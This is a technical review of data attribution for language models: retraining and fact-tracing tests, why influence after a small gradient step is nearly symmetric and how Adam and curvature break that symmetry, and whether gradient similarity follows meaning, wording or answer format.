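AdamW-influence and MAGIC calculate how an example's effect passes through each later update. EK-FAC and TrackStar are influence functions that use only the finished model. The sampled version of AdamW-influence, which uses a random selection of gradient entries, is the best one to compare across models because it fit in memory on all three.

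Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 correlations are all higher than those Li and colleagues found with a model of the same size, but Liu and colleagues had an easier task. They used each sequence in only one of 16 updates, so few updates followed it, whereas Li and colleagues used each sequence three times over 384 updates. Liu and colleagues also fixed the seed, so they measured each sequence's effect in one particular run and did not show that it would be similar under another seed.

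Another test by Li and colleagues is more relevant to fine-tuning. They trained GPT2-small five times on each of 100 random halves of a larger dataset, then checked whether the summed influence scores of the examples in each half predicted the model's loss. They compared these results with each attribution method's tail-patch score, which measures the effect of taking one extra training step on the examples the method ranks highest. Methods that did better on one test generally did better on the other. A short fine-tuning step can therefore help to choose between attribution methods, but the comparison averages over many examples and does not validate any single entry in an influence matrix.

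### When many documents teach the same fact

Besides retraining, researchers can check influence scores against documents known to have taught the model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each one. Some facts concerned made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects into queues. The team varied the number of documents per fact and trained three models with different seeds for each setting.

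The measure was recall, the share of a fact's N documents that appeared among a method's N top-ranked documents. With 50 made-up functions, raising the number of documents per function from 1 to 50 cut the recall of TRAK, another gradient-based method, from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of EK-FAC from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test questions cut TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25, the keyword search, did well throughout, partly because the made-up names made the right documents easy to find.

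One cause is the usual loss, whose gradient for a token with predicted probability p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. When the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the loss gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient, even if the token states the fact in question. Averaging over a long document then dilutes that token's contribution further. In one setting with 50 documents per function and imitation documents, a simple gradient comparison had a recall of 0.01. Using the log-odds gradient raised recall to 0.35, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 1.00.

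Recall in this benchmark does not measure leave-one-out effects, because every document that teaches a fact counts as a correct answer, even when the others make it redundant. A method could rank the documents badly and still predict correctly that each has almost no leave-one-out effect. But Yu and colleagues' log-odds gradient also improved predictions of retraining results on a separate fact-tracing benchmark, by up to 4.9 times, so it does more than help find relevant text.

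The factor (1 − p) is also why another step of plain gradient descent on a sentence the model already predicts confidently has little effect.

### How many runs a claim about one example needs

The number depends on which effect the claim is about.

| Procedure | What it estimates | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one example | The effect of a little more training on this finished model | Wordings, made-up words and starting models |
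| Replaying a run without the example | The effect of the example in this particular run | One exact replay is enough for this run; other seeds for anything wider |
| Retraining with many seeds | The average effect over training runs | Pairs of runs with shared seeds |
| Comparing distributions of models | Changes in the average, the spread or the shape | Many runs with and without the example |
| Influence function | The effect of a small push on the finished model, with other predictions held nearly fixed | Checkpoints from different seeds |

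With dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network) disabled, one step on one example involves almost no randomness, so repeating it with another seed would give nearly the same number and add little confidence. Matelsky and colleagues' ten draws of made-up words are more informative because they show whether a result depends on "klarbu" in particular. But all ten draws started from the same Phi-3 weights, so they can't show what would happen in another model.

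For an average leave-one-out effect, a small pilot gives an estimate of s, the standard deviation of the paired differences. If e is the smallest effect worth detecting, the number of pairs that makes e equal to two standard errors is

pairs = 4 × (s/e)²

That comes to 16 pairs if s is twice e, and 100 if it is five times e. With that many pairs, an effect of exactly size e would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Roughly doubling the number of pairs raises the chance of detection to 80%. Changes in spread take more runs to detect. By the same two-standard-error rule, detecting a 10% change in the standard deviation of a roughly normal output takes about 400 runs with the example and 400 without it.

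By this formula, the 50 paired seeds in the *LoRIF* test can resolve an individual effect only if it is at least 28% of s. They can still be enough to compare attribution methods, since the correlations pool 50 examples and 487 texts. Using such a test to pick out the most influential example is riskier. Among 1,000 examples with no effect, about 45 would have estimated effects more than two standard errors from zero, and the largest estimate would look like a real effect. A researcher who finds an example this way should measure its effect again with new seeds.

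## Why small gradient steps make influence nearly symmetric

After one short step of plain gradient descent on text A, the loss on text B falls by almost exactly as much as the loss on A would fall after the same step on B. This symmetry follows from the arithmetic of the step, whatever the two texts mean. It conflicts with some of the properties that Matelsky and colleagues want influence to have, which require one text to affect another more than the reverse.

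### The dot product of two gradients

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on text i at the original weights θ₀, and η the learning rate. One step on text i moves the weights to

θᵢ = θ₀ − η gᵢ

For a short step, a Taylor expansion gives the loss on text j at the new weights:

L(xⱼ; θᵢ) = L(xⱼ; θ₀) − η gᵢ · gⱼ + terms of order η²

Empirical influence is the old loss minus the new one, so

Mᵢⱼ ≈ η gᵢ · gⱼ

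The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so Mⱼᵢ has the same value as Mᵢⱼ.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 0) for text A and (1, 1) for text B. A step on A lowers B's loss by η × (2×1 + 0×1) = 2η, and a step on B lowers A's loss by the same amount. If B's gradient were (−1, 1), a step on either text would raise the other's loss by 2η. If it were (0, 1), a step on either text would have no first-order effect on the other's loss.

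Each diagonal entry in the formula is η times the squared length of the text's own gradient, so it should be positive. Training on one text can still lower another text's loss more than its own. If two texts have gradients (1, 0) and (3, 0), a step on the first lowers its own loss by η and the second's by 3η. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry would hide the symmetry here, because the first text's influence on the second would become 300% and the second's influence on the first 33%. A test for symmetry therefore needs the undivided matrix.

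### How Adam breaks the symmetry

The derivation assumes that the weights move in proportion to the gradient. Adam's first step after a reset depends on little more than the sign of each gradient entry, so influence can become asymmetric. In the two-weight example, a step on A moves the weights by −η(1, 0) and lowers B's loss by η. A step on B moves them by −η(1, 1) and lowers A's loss by 2η. B now appears to have twice as much influence on A as A has on B, although the gradients have not changed.

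With three weights, influence in the two directions can even have opposite signs. If the two texts have gradients (3, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), plain gradient descent gives an influence of +η both ways. If the update uses only the gradient's signs, training on the first text makes the second less likely (an influence of −η), while training on the second makes the first more likely (+η).

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) derived the general formula for this early stage of Adam. The formula, which they call the "Asymmetric SignGD Kernel", multiplies the gradient for the observed input by the sign of the gradient for the training input. They also found that fine-tuning with only the signs of the gradients performed about as well as Adam, so the approximation is realistic for short runs.

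Adam is less asymmetric once it has been running for a while. Its estimate of each weight's typical gradient size then comes mostly from earlier data, and at the usual settings the newest example contributes only 0.1% of it. Adam therefore divides the gradients of A and B by nearly the same numbers, which keeps the influence nearly symmetric. If the typical sizes are 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the influence in the two-weight example is 0.5η in both directions. One example can still dominate the estimate for weights that earlier data hardly moved.

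Resetting the optimiser stops one training example from affecting the next row of the matrix, but it also returns Adam to the stage where its steps depend most on gradient signs. Keeping the old state carries over Adam's momentum, an average of recent gradients. That momentum pushes the weights the same way whichever example comes next, so it adds the same amount to every entry in a column. Researchers can avoid both effects by using plain gradient descent.

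The choice of optimiser also matters over whole training runs. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's performance by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with plain stochastic gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.06. Noise in the retraining probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but their formula for Adam also gives a reason to expect disagreement, because it multiplies the test gradient by the direction Adam moves the weights instead of by the training gradient. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* traces the same problem to the way each gradient also affects the number Adam divides it by. According to the review of earlier work in *OptiSelect* (2026), scores that account for Adam consistently chose better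 fine-tuning data for Adam-trained models than scores that ignore it.

Since the optimiser behind the Phi-3 matrices is unknown, some of their asymmetry could have come from Adam.

### Three factors in one step

The dot product gives the size of an effect without explaining it. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a plain gradient step into three factors:

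change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G

They illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network gives each of the ten possible labels a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They train the network for one gradient step on an image of a 4 and look at how its predictions for other images change.

**G, the residual**, is the network's prediction for the training image minus the correct answer. Suppose there are only three labels, and the network gives the image of a 4 probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "9" and 0.1 for "0". The correct answer is (1, 0, 0), so G is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The minus sign in the formula reverses these signs, which pushes the prediction towards "4" and away from the other labels.

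**K, the empirical neural tangent kernel**, determines how much of this push reaches another image. It contains the products of the two images' logit gradients, so it is large when the same weights affect both images' logits in similar ways. Ren and Sutherland treat it as the model's measure of how similar two images are. In their network, the kernel is larger between a 4 and a 9, which look alike, than between a 4 and a 0.

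**A, the normalisation**, depends only on the current prediction for the observed image. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change.

Suppose that η times K passes on half of each push to an image of a 9. The probabilities for that image then change as follows:

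| Label | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| "9" | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| "0" | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, a gradient step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to label an image of a 9 as "4". The step also raised the probability of "4" for other images of a 4, as it should, and barely changed the predictions for an image of a 0. Over many steps, these effects built up, and the network assigned extra probability to "9" for images of a 4.

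The build-up depends on the kernel staying fairly stable. Ren and Sutherland computed the kernel for 200 images over 1,000 epochs. Its overall size changed a lot, but after roughly the first 30 epochs, the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed much the same. Ren adds that the extra confidence gradually disappears as training converges. The shrinking residuals would explain this, since G approaches zero for images the network has learned.

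Ren and Sutherland describe the pairing between digits as "not strictly" symmetric, because A and G differ between the two directions. In the worked example, this asymmetry appears in the probabilities of the wrong labels. To first order, learning the 4 raises the log-probability of "4" for the image of a 9 by 0.27, while learning the 9 raises the log-probability of "9" for the image of a 4 by only 0.17. This is compatible with the symmetric dot product because an influence matrix records the loss on the correct label. Learning either digit lowers the log-probability of the correct label for the other digit's image by 0.08.

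The match is exact to first order. The row of A for the correct label equals the correct answer minus the prediction, which is the residual for the observed image with its sign reversed. The influence on the loss is therefore

influence ≈ η × (residual of observed example) × K × (residual of training example)

Swapping the two examples in the formula gives the same number. Two similar images can also have a negative influence on each other under this formula, when the kernel is large but their residuals point in conflicting directions.

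For language models, Ren and Sutherland add up the effects of every training token on each observed token. The per-token loss averages these sums over the observed text. Each of the seven tokens in "a klarbu is a pimjon" has its own residual, and the kernel for each depends on the words before it. A token the model gives low probability, such as the first fragment of "pimjon", has a larger residual than a high-probability one such as "is", so it contributes more to the influence in both directions.

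### How symmetric measured influence is

Matelsky and colleagues fine-tuned their clothing classifier on single digits and got a largely symmetric influence matrix. Images of the same digit helped one another most, which produced blocks along the diagonal. Different digits, such as 2 and 9, also affected one another, about equally in both directions.

Matelsky and colleagues explain the symmetry by suggesting that the network is in the kernel regime, where the neural tangent kernel stays nearly constant during training. Symmetry after one short step doesn't require a stable kernel, because the first-order result holds at any weights where the loss is smooth, even if the kernel would change completely later. A stable kernel matters when the researcher takes several steps. Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour as training in which each step changes the outputs almost linearly and the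 output gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often met these conditions when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word.

The 2024 paper also writes the symmetry as an equality between the loss on p after training on t and the loss on t after training on p. The changes in loss should match instead. If the losses start at 5 and 3, equal drops of 0.1 leave them at 4.9 and 2.9, which are still unequal.

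The Phi-3 matrices were less symmetric. Matelsky and colleagues call them "generally asymmetrical", although in every domain they were more symmetric than the matrices made by putting the same texts in the prompt. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to prompting, which involves no gradient step.

Symmetry can also hold between models trained to completion. The influence function estimate from the previous section multiplies two gradients with the inverse Hessian between them, and swapping the gradients doesn't change the result. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this symmetry holds when models are actually retrained. They compared how much the loss on a test example changed when they removed a training example with how much the loss on that training example changed when they added the test example to the training data.

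The first experiments used logistic regression, whose training loss has a single best solution, so that randomness in training could not obscure the effect of one example. The correlation between the two directions of influence was 0.998 on handwritten digits, 0.994 on clothing and 0.967 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.90, 0.73 and 0.81. Many examples had almost the same small influence, so slight differences could reorder them. A few examples with large effects kept the ordinary correlation high.

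For a convolutional network, Ko and colleagues measured influence between groups of training images and a set of test images, because noise between runs would have hidden the effect of one example. The correlations were 0.964, 0.975 and 0.855 on the same three datasets. With only 50 test images, the correlation for CIFAR-10 fell to 0.69.

The group results are weaker evidence for symmetry than they look. Ko and colleagues gave 30 groups different shares of wrong labels, from none to all, to make the effects larger. A group full of wrong labels harms predictions on clean test images, and adding clean test images to the training set makes the wrong labels harder to fit. The share of wrong labels alone could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if influence between individual images were less symmetric. A high correlation also shows only that influence in the two directions rises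 and falls together, so it could still be consistently larger in one direction.

Even approximate symmetry is useful, because it justifies fine-tuning on the target and checking the training examples, as Berdoz and colleagues did. Ko and colleagues tested a similar method by looking for test images that also appeared in the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their method ranked the duplicate first every time and took 0.3 minutes per image, while the best influence-function setting they tried ranked it first 45% of the time and took 15 minutes. Duplicates are an easy case, since identical images with identical labels have identical gradients. The texts that Berdoz and colleagues compared are much less alike.

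### Longer steps and different losses

Longer steps bring in curvature. The next term in the Taylor expansion is

−(η²/2) gᵢᵀ Hⱼ gᵢ

where Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on text j. The influence in the other direction contains gⱼ and Hᵢ instead, and nothing forces the two terms to be equal.

In the two-weight example, suppose that B's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and A's loss has none. With a learning rate of 0.01, the influence of A on B is 0.018 and the influence of B on A is 0.020, a gap of 10%. With a learning rate of 0.001, the influences are 0.00198 and 0.00200, a gap of 1%. The percentage gap shrinks because each influence is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the absolute difference caused by curvature is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

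The symmetry also requires using the same loss for training and testing. Suppose a researcher trains on the average loss per token but measures influence on the total loss of a sentence. If one sentence has 7 tokens and the other 14, the shorter sentence's influence on the longer one will be twice the longer sentence's influence on the shorter one. The tail-patch test has a similar mismatch, because it trains on a whole passage but measures the effect only on the answer to a question.

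These causes respond differently when the researcher lowers the learning rate, which gives a way to tell them apart:

| Cause of asymmetry | As a share of total influence, when the learning rate falls |
|---|---|
| Curvature | Shrinks |
| Sign-like first step of Adam | Stays about the same |
| Leftover momentum | Stays about the same, and appears as an equal shift within each column |
| Different losses for training and testing | Stays about the same |

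The test works only while the weight changes are large enough to survive rounding. Below that, rounding errors can create asymmetry of their own.

Ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps with an adaptive optimiser, and developers often judge the result by accuracy instead of loss. Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured influence between types of training task under these conditions in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. They used one collection of neuroscience papers to generate eight types of question, including definitions and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of 6,000 examples and measured accuracy on a question type missing from the mixture.

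The result was far from symmetric. Siboni and Rostami found that the correlation between influences in the two directions, which would be 1 in a perfectly symmetric matrix, was 0.30 for Qwen3-32B and 0.29 for Mistral-24B. For Qwen3-32B, replacing an average task type in the mixture with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, while replacing one with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Noise would lower the correlations even if the true influences were symmetric, so they also tested each of the 28 pairs of task types separately. The two directions differed reliably in 14 pairs for Qwen3-32B and 13 for Mistral-24B. In 3 of those pairs for Qwen3-32B and 4 for Mistral-24B, the influences clearly had opposite signs.

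This is consistent with the first-order result, because the experiment departs from its assumptions in several ways. The models trained for a full epoch, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than training loss. Training can make the right answer more likely without making the model's answer correct, and the same change in loss can affect accuracy more on one task than on another. Siboni and Rostami also measured each effect relative to the average task type for the same target, which shifts each column by a different amount. Their results still show that a symmetric measure of task similarity is a poor guide to choosing which tasks to train on.

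### What symmetry rules out

Symmetry means that two texts influence each other equally, so it conflicts with any requirement that one influence the other more. The conflict is clearest with noisy data. Matelsky and colleagues want clean examples to affect noisy ones far more than the reverse, but the first-order term makes the two effects equal, which they call "concerning". Symmetry would also be a problem if "all mammals have hearts" should affect "elephants have hearts" more than the reverse.

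A larger model or better training data would not remove this conflict. The derivation does not depend on what the model knows, so even a model that reasoned perfectly about mammals would have symmetric influence after one short step of plain gradient descent. The listed properties that require a one-way effect between two texts are incompatible with this learning rule, so we learn little about a particular model when it violates them.

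However, symmetry places no restriction on two entries in the same row. Training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" could make that sentence much more likely and "a pimjon is a klarbu" only slightly more likely. Symmetry requires only that training on the first sentence affect the second as much as training on the second affects the first. Likewise, a model trained on a chain of causes from A to Z could favour "A causes Z" over "Z causes A" without violating symmetry, so symmetry doesn't explain Phi-3's failure to do so.

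If one claim implies another, that alone probably shouldn't make the influence between them asymmetric in a good reasoner, either. Suppose that, out of 100 shapes, 50 are rectangles and 10 of those are squares. Learning that a hidden shape is a square raises the probability that it is a rectangle from 0.5 to 1. Learning that it is a rectangle raises the probability that it is a square from 0.1 to 0.2. Both probabilities double, so both log-probabilities rise by 0.69, although only the first inference is certain. By Bayes' rule, the two changes in log-probability are equal for any pair of claims.

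The comparison with empirical influence is only an analogy, since per-token loss doesn't measure the probability that a claim is true. But the comparison shows that a change in log-probability can fail to reveal the direction of an implication. In the example, the final probabilities of 1 and 0.2 reveal the direction.

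## Whether influence fades with distance in meaning

The first property Matelsky and colleagues proposed is that influence should fall as semantic distance grows. This is compatible with the symmetry of influence under short gradient steps, because the distance in meaning between two texts is also the same in both directions. Their image classifier roughly had this property, but in language models, influence often follows wording, style and answer format more closely than meaning.

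### Turning the property into a test

Matelsky and colleagues want influence to decrease with distance in a "semantically meaningful embedding space". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and embedding models learn to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. To test this, a researcher can fine-tune on one text, compute its distance to every other text, and check whether the entries in its row of the influence matrix fall as distance rises.

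Testing whether influence fades with distance in meaning is informative only if the researcher measures distance without using the model's own gradients. If two gradients have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2gᵢ · gⱼ, while the first-order influence is η gᵢ · gⱼ. Influence therefore falls as this distance grows, whatever the model has learned.

The test should also correct for gradient length, because training on one text can lower another text's loss more than its own, as the previous section showed. Dividing each entry Mᵢⱼ by √(MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ) does this. After a short step of plain gradient descent, the result is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' gradients, which is 1 for a text with itself and at most 1 for any other pair.

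### Where the property gives the wrong answer

"A klarbu is a pimjon" and "a klarbu is not a pimjon" share their subject and nearly all their words, so most embeddings place them close together. The property then requires a large positive influence between them, even though evidence for one claim is evidence against the other. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that the gradients of facts and their negations were also very similar, so a small training step that makes a fact more likely tends to make its negation more likely too.

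Texts distant in meaning can also be relevant to each other. Learning that a town's only bridge has closed should make "the morning ferry was full" more likely, even though the two sentences have different subjects. Researchers in knowledge editing, which changes single facts inside a trained model, have studied such consequences. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) argues that changing one fact implies changes to related ones, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make those related changes. It also says that some facts should stay the same. For example, editing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland.

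It would be better if the size of the influence depended on how relevant one text is to the other, and its sign on the logical relation between them. Semantic distance is a reasonable substitute for relevance across a large random collection, where most pairs of texts are unrelated. It works less well for the klarbu sentences, which use the same few nouns and differ mainly in their logical relations.

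### Digits and invented words

The same-digit blocks in the image matrix fit the idea that influence fades with distance in meaning, and Matelsky and colleagues attribute the influence between 2 and 9 to their similar shapes. However, all images of a 7 also share an assigned clothing label, so a general shift towards "shoe" would improve the model's predictions for any of them. Giving half of the 7s a different label would show how much of the effect comes from their appearance.

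For Phi-3, the paper reports "strong word dependence and weak meaning dependence". Influence varied greatly with the particular invented words, although replacing one nonsense noun with another doesn't change the relations between the sentences. The unrelated sentence about frogs and the other sentences had a slightly negative influence on each other. The property predicts small values for an unrelated text, but zero would be better. The team drew these conclusions by comparing entries whose relations it knew by design, and the paper gives no correlation between influence and a measured distance.

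After training on a sentence, Phi-3 also often improved more on another entry than on the sentence itself. This may be partly because the loss is measured per token. In the earlier spelling example, training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" improved only the fragments "bu" and "jon", and the sentence gained 0.20 per token. The transitivity domain also includes the single word "klarbu", which has only two tokens and would gain 0.35 per token, so the model would seem to have learned more about the word than about the sentence. Dividing by √(MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ) would help separate this effect from a real failure to learn.

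### Answers to the wrong question

Ren and Sutherland tested many kinds of similarity at once by tracking how likely a model was to give different responses to the same question. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 or 1.8 billion. The training set had 5,000 questions with preferred answers, drawn from one of two public collections of better and worse chatbot responses. For 500 of these questions, they prepared several alternative responses and measured the log-probability of each every 25 updates.

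| Response to the question | Relation to the trained answer | Change during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The trained answer | Identical | Rose throughout |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of it | Same meaning, other words | Rose slightly, then fell |
| The less preferred answer | Same question | Rose slightly, then fell |
| An answer from the test set | Different question | Rose slightly, then fell |
| A random English sentence | Unrelated | Rose slightly, then fell |
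| An answer to another training question | Different question | Rose throughout, but more slowly |
| The trained answer's words, shuffled | Same words, no grammar | Fell throughout |
| Random words | Unrelated, no grammar | Fell throughout |

The rephrasings changed in likelihood in the same way as the random English sentences, although they were much closer in meaning to the trained answer. The shuffled answers only became less likely, so sharing words with the trained answer was not enough to make a response more likely. The responses that became more likely at first were all fluent English.

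Ren and Sutherland explain the curves with two opposing pressures. A training step raises the probability of responses that are similar to the trained answer under the model's kernel. But the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, so making the trained answer more likely pushes the others down. The upward pressure weakens as the model learns the answer and its residuals shrink, so the probabilities of the similar responses start to fall.

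The probability of answers to other training questions kept rising because the model was also training on those answers, paired with their own questions. The probability of test-set answers, which the model never trained on, did not. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more likely to answer one question with what it learned for another. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why some kinds of hallucination become more common after fine-tuning.

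Ren and Sutherland also fine-tuned models on different types of response and measured how the probabilities of the other types changed. ChatGPT's responses strongly influenced one another, however much they differed in meaning. They suspect that ChatGPT often uses certain phrases that make its writing recognisable. These effects built up over thousands of examples, so they don't show how much a single example contributed.

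In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared individual texts instead. They took 500 pairs of sentences from a benchmark with human similarity ratings and measured each pair's similarity in an embedding space and in the gradients of Llama-2-7B. They found that embedding similarity did not predict gradient similarity, though they report no correlation coefficient.

### Answer format against task

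Content and format are usually correlated in fine-tuning data. For instance, tests of factual knowledge are often multiple choice, so two examples with similar gradients might share a skill or only a format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated content from format by rewriting the same questions in different formats.

They used five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science, and predicting the output of computer code. They put each into seven answer formats from three classes:

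- True/False and Yes/No.
- A choice of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- JSON, a structured data format.

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the weights that convert tokens into numbers and back, where shared answer words alone could make gradients similar. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets.

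Raw averages are hard to compare, because the gradients vary more within some datasets than others, and this variation lowers the average. Kim and colleagues correct for it with the formula

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B ÷ √(c_A × c_B)

where c_A and c_B are the average cosines between different examples within each dataset. If these are 0.25 and 0.16, the divisor is 0.2, and a raw average of 0.08 becomes 0.4.

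The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for pairs of datasets with the same format but different tasks, and near 0 for pairs with the same task but formats from different classes. The 280 pairs that shared neither a task nor a format class averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Format affected the cosine more than task did in all eight models, which came from four families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The same was true throughout the pretraining of OLMo, an openly documented model, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and after its later stages of fine-tuning.

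Kim and colleagues also looked at data chosen by LESS, which selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target test. LESS had picked the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three tests. Examples answered with an option letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, which has short answers.

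For MMLU, the 3.7-fold increase raises option letters from 0.9% of the pool to only about 3% of the selection. The smaller factor for TydiQA changes the selection more, because it raises short answers from a quarter of the pool to nearly half of the selection.

### What gradient similarity can establish

First-order influence is proportional to the cosine between two gradients, so a cosine near zero implies almost no influence. The results from Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that training on a mathematics question with a True/False answer should, on average, barely change the loss on mathematics questions with lettered options. They did not fine-tune models to test this prediction, and Adam or a long training run could produce a different result.

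We can also learn little about individual facts from the averages. Two trivia questions share a task even if one is about pulsars and the other about painters. Comparing 64 examples with 64 others gives 4,096 pairs, at most 64 of which are the same question in two formats. Even if those pairs had a corrected cosine of 0.5, they would add only 0.008 to the average, well within the range of ±0.02 that Kim and colleagues treat as zero. Their experiment shows that sharing a type of task does little to align gradients across format classes, but sharing a fact might still align them.

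The answers in the experiment were also unusually short. An answer like "True" or "B" contains little besides its format, whereas a sentence about klarbus states the new fact in full. Format would probably matter less if the loss covered the whole text.

Similarity between datasets can also be much stronger than similarity between individual examples. If gradients within each dataset have an average cosine of 0.1, a corrected similarity of 0.4 between two datasets corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.04 between their individual gradients. One example would then typically have a weak effect on another, even when their formats match.

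Kim and colleagues dispute the explanation that LESS works by finding examples of the relevant reasoning skills. Their results do not show that LESS fails to improve models, and they accept that training data in the right format often raises test scores.

### Relevant content in pretraining data

Two studies from late 2026 found more relevant content among influential examples. Both used influence functions to rank sentences from pretraining data, so they concern what a model learns from a whole corpus rather than the effect of fine-tuning on one example.

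Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test cases that only the models trained on the full data got right, and checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores contained that pattern or fact.

The results depended on what the model had to learn. For sentences such as "There are few cars", where English allows "few" but not "all", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. The share was at most 51% both for words such as "anymore", which need a negative context, and for rules about word order in questions. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", it was at most 30%. The keyword search BM25 always found relevant sentences for the reflexives because it only had to match the pronoun.

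Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both of the things that a fact connects, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, with one of the three scoring methods, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two and 19% mentioned both. A sentence that mentions only Paris is close in topic to the statement that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't state the fact. Such sentences are much more common than sentences that mention both, which may account for part of the result. The study used a single seed.

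Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether the sentences with high scores actually mattered. They trained small models (67 million parameters) on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models without these sentences.

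Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12, and it appeared for every phenomenon in all five models. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

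The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than the random ones did, scoring 1.15 to 1.33 times as high on BM25, but they were much more similar in grammar. Dai and colleagues counted how many of the structural features of each phenomenon a sentence had, and the influential sentences had a median of 4.7 times as many as the random ones. Removing the sentences with the most similar vocabulary also did less damage. Grammatical structure is the relevant content in these tests, so the result doesn't show that influence follows meaning in general.

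The pretraining studies are compatible with the finding that format dominates. Sentences in a corpus such as Wikipedia are mostly ordinary prose, so their format varies little. Both studies also compared influence on a correct sentence with influence on an incorrect one that had almost the same words, which cancels much of the effect of shared wording. With the effects of format and wording largely removed, the effect of relevant content should be easier to detect than in fine-tuning data that mixes several answer formats.

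### Which distance predicts influence best

In the tail-patch tests described earlier, Chang and colleagues also selected passages with Gecko, a text-embedding model. An extra training step on Gecko's top passages from C4 raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.54%, compared with 0.83% for BM25 and 1.95% for the cosine similarity of gradients. Yet Gecko was much better than the gradient methods at finding passages that stated the fact.

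Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, found a similar order for groups of examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on different subsets of data and scored each method on how well it predicted the resulting losses. A score of 100 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no relation between the predicted and actual losses. The table shows the average over four datasets and the results for two of them.

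| Basis of the prediction | Average | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's last hidden layer | 3.86 | 0.74 | 11.94 |
| Text embeddings (GTE-Small) | 7.65 | 0.92 | 26.80 |
| Weighted word overlap (TF-IDF) | 9.98 | 2.52 | 24.94 |
| Gradients (TracIn) | 11.33 | 14.75 | 10.60 |
| Gradients adjusted for Adam (LESS) | 16.16 | 16.40 | 25.63 |
| Gradients adjusted for curvature (LoGra) | 18.45 | 19.75 | 26.82 |
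| Encoder trained on measured effects (AirRep) | 26.23 | 21.11 | 46.08 |

Text embeddings predicted almost nothing on FLAN, a mixture of 66 language tasks. On SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe responses, embeddings did as well as the best gradient method. One possible reason is that SafeRLHF responses differ mainly in whether they are safe, which an embedding can represent, while FLAN examples also differ in task and answer format, which makes similarity in subject less useful.

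Sun and colleagues built AirRep from the same small embedding model that scored 7.65. They trained it on the measured effects of 10,000 fine-tuning runs and added a way to combine the examples in a group. AirRep's higher score shows that a text's wording contains much more information about its influence than an ordinary embedding captures.

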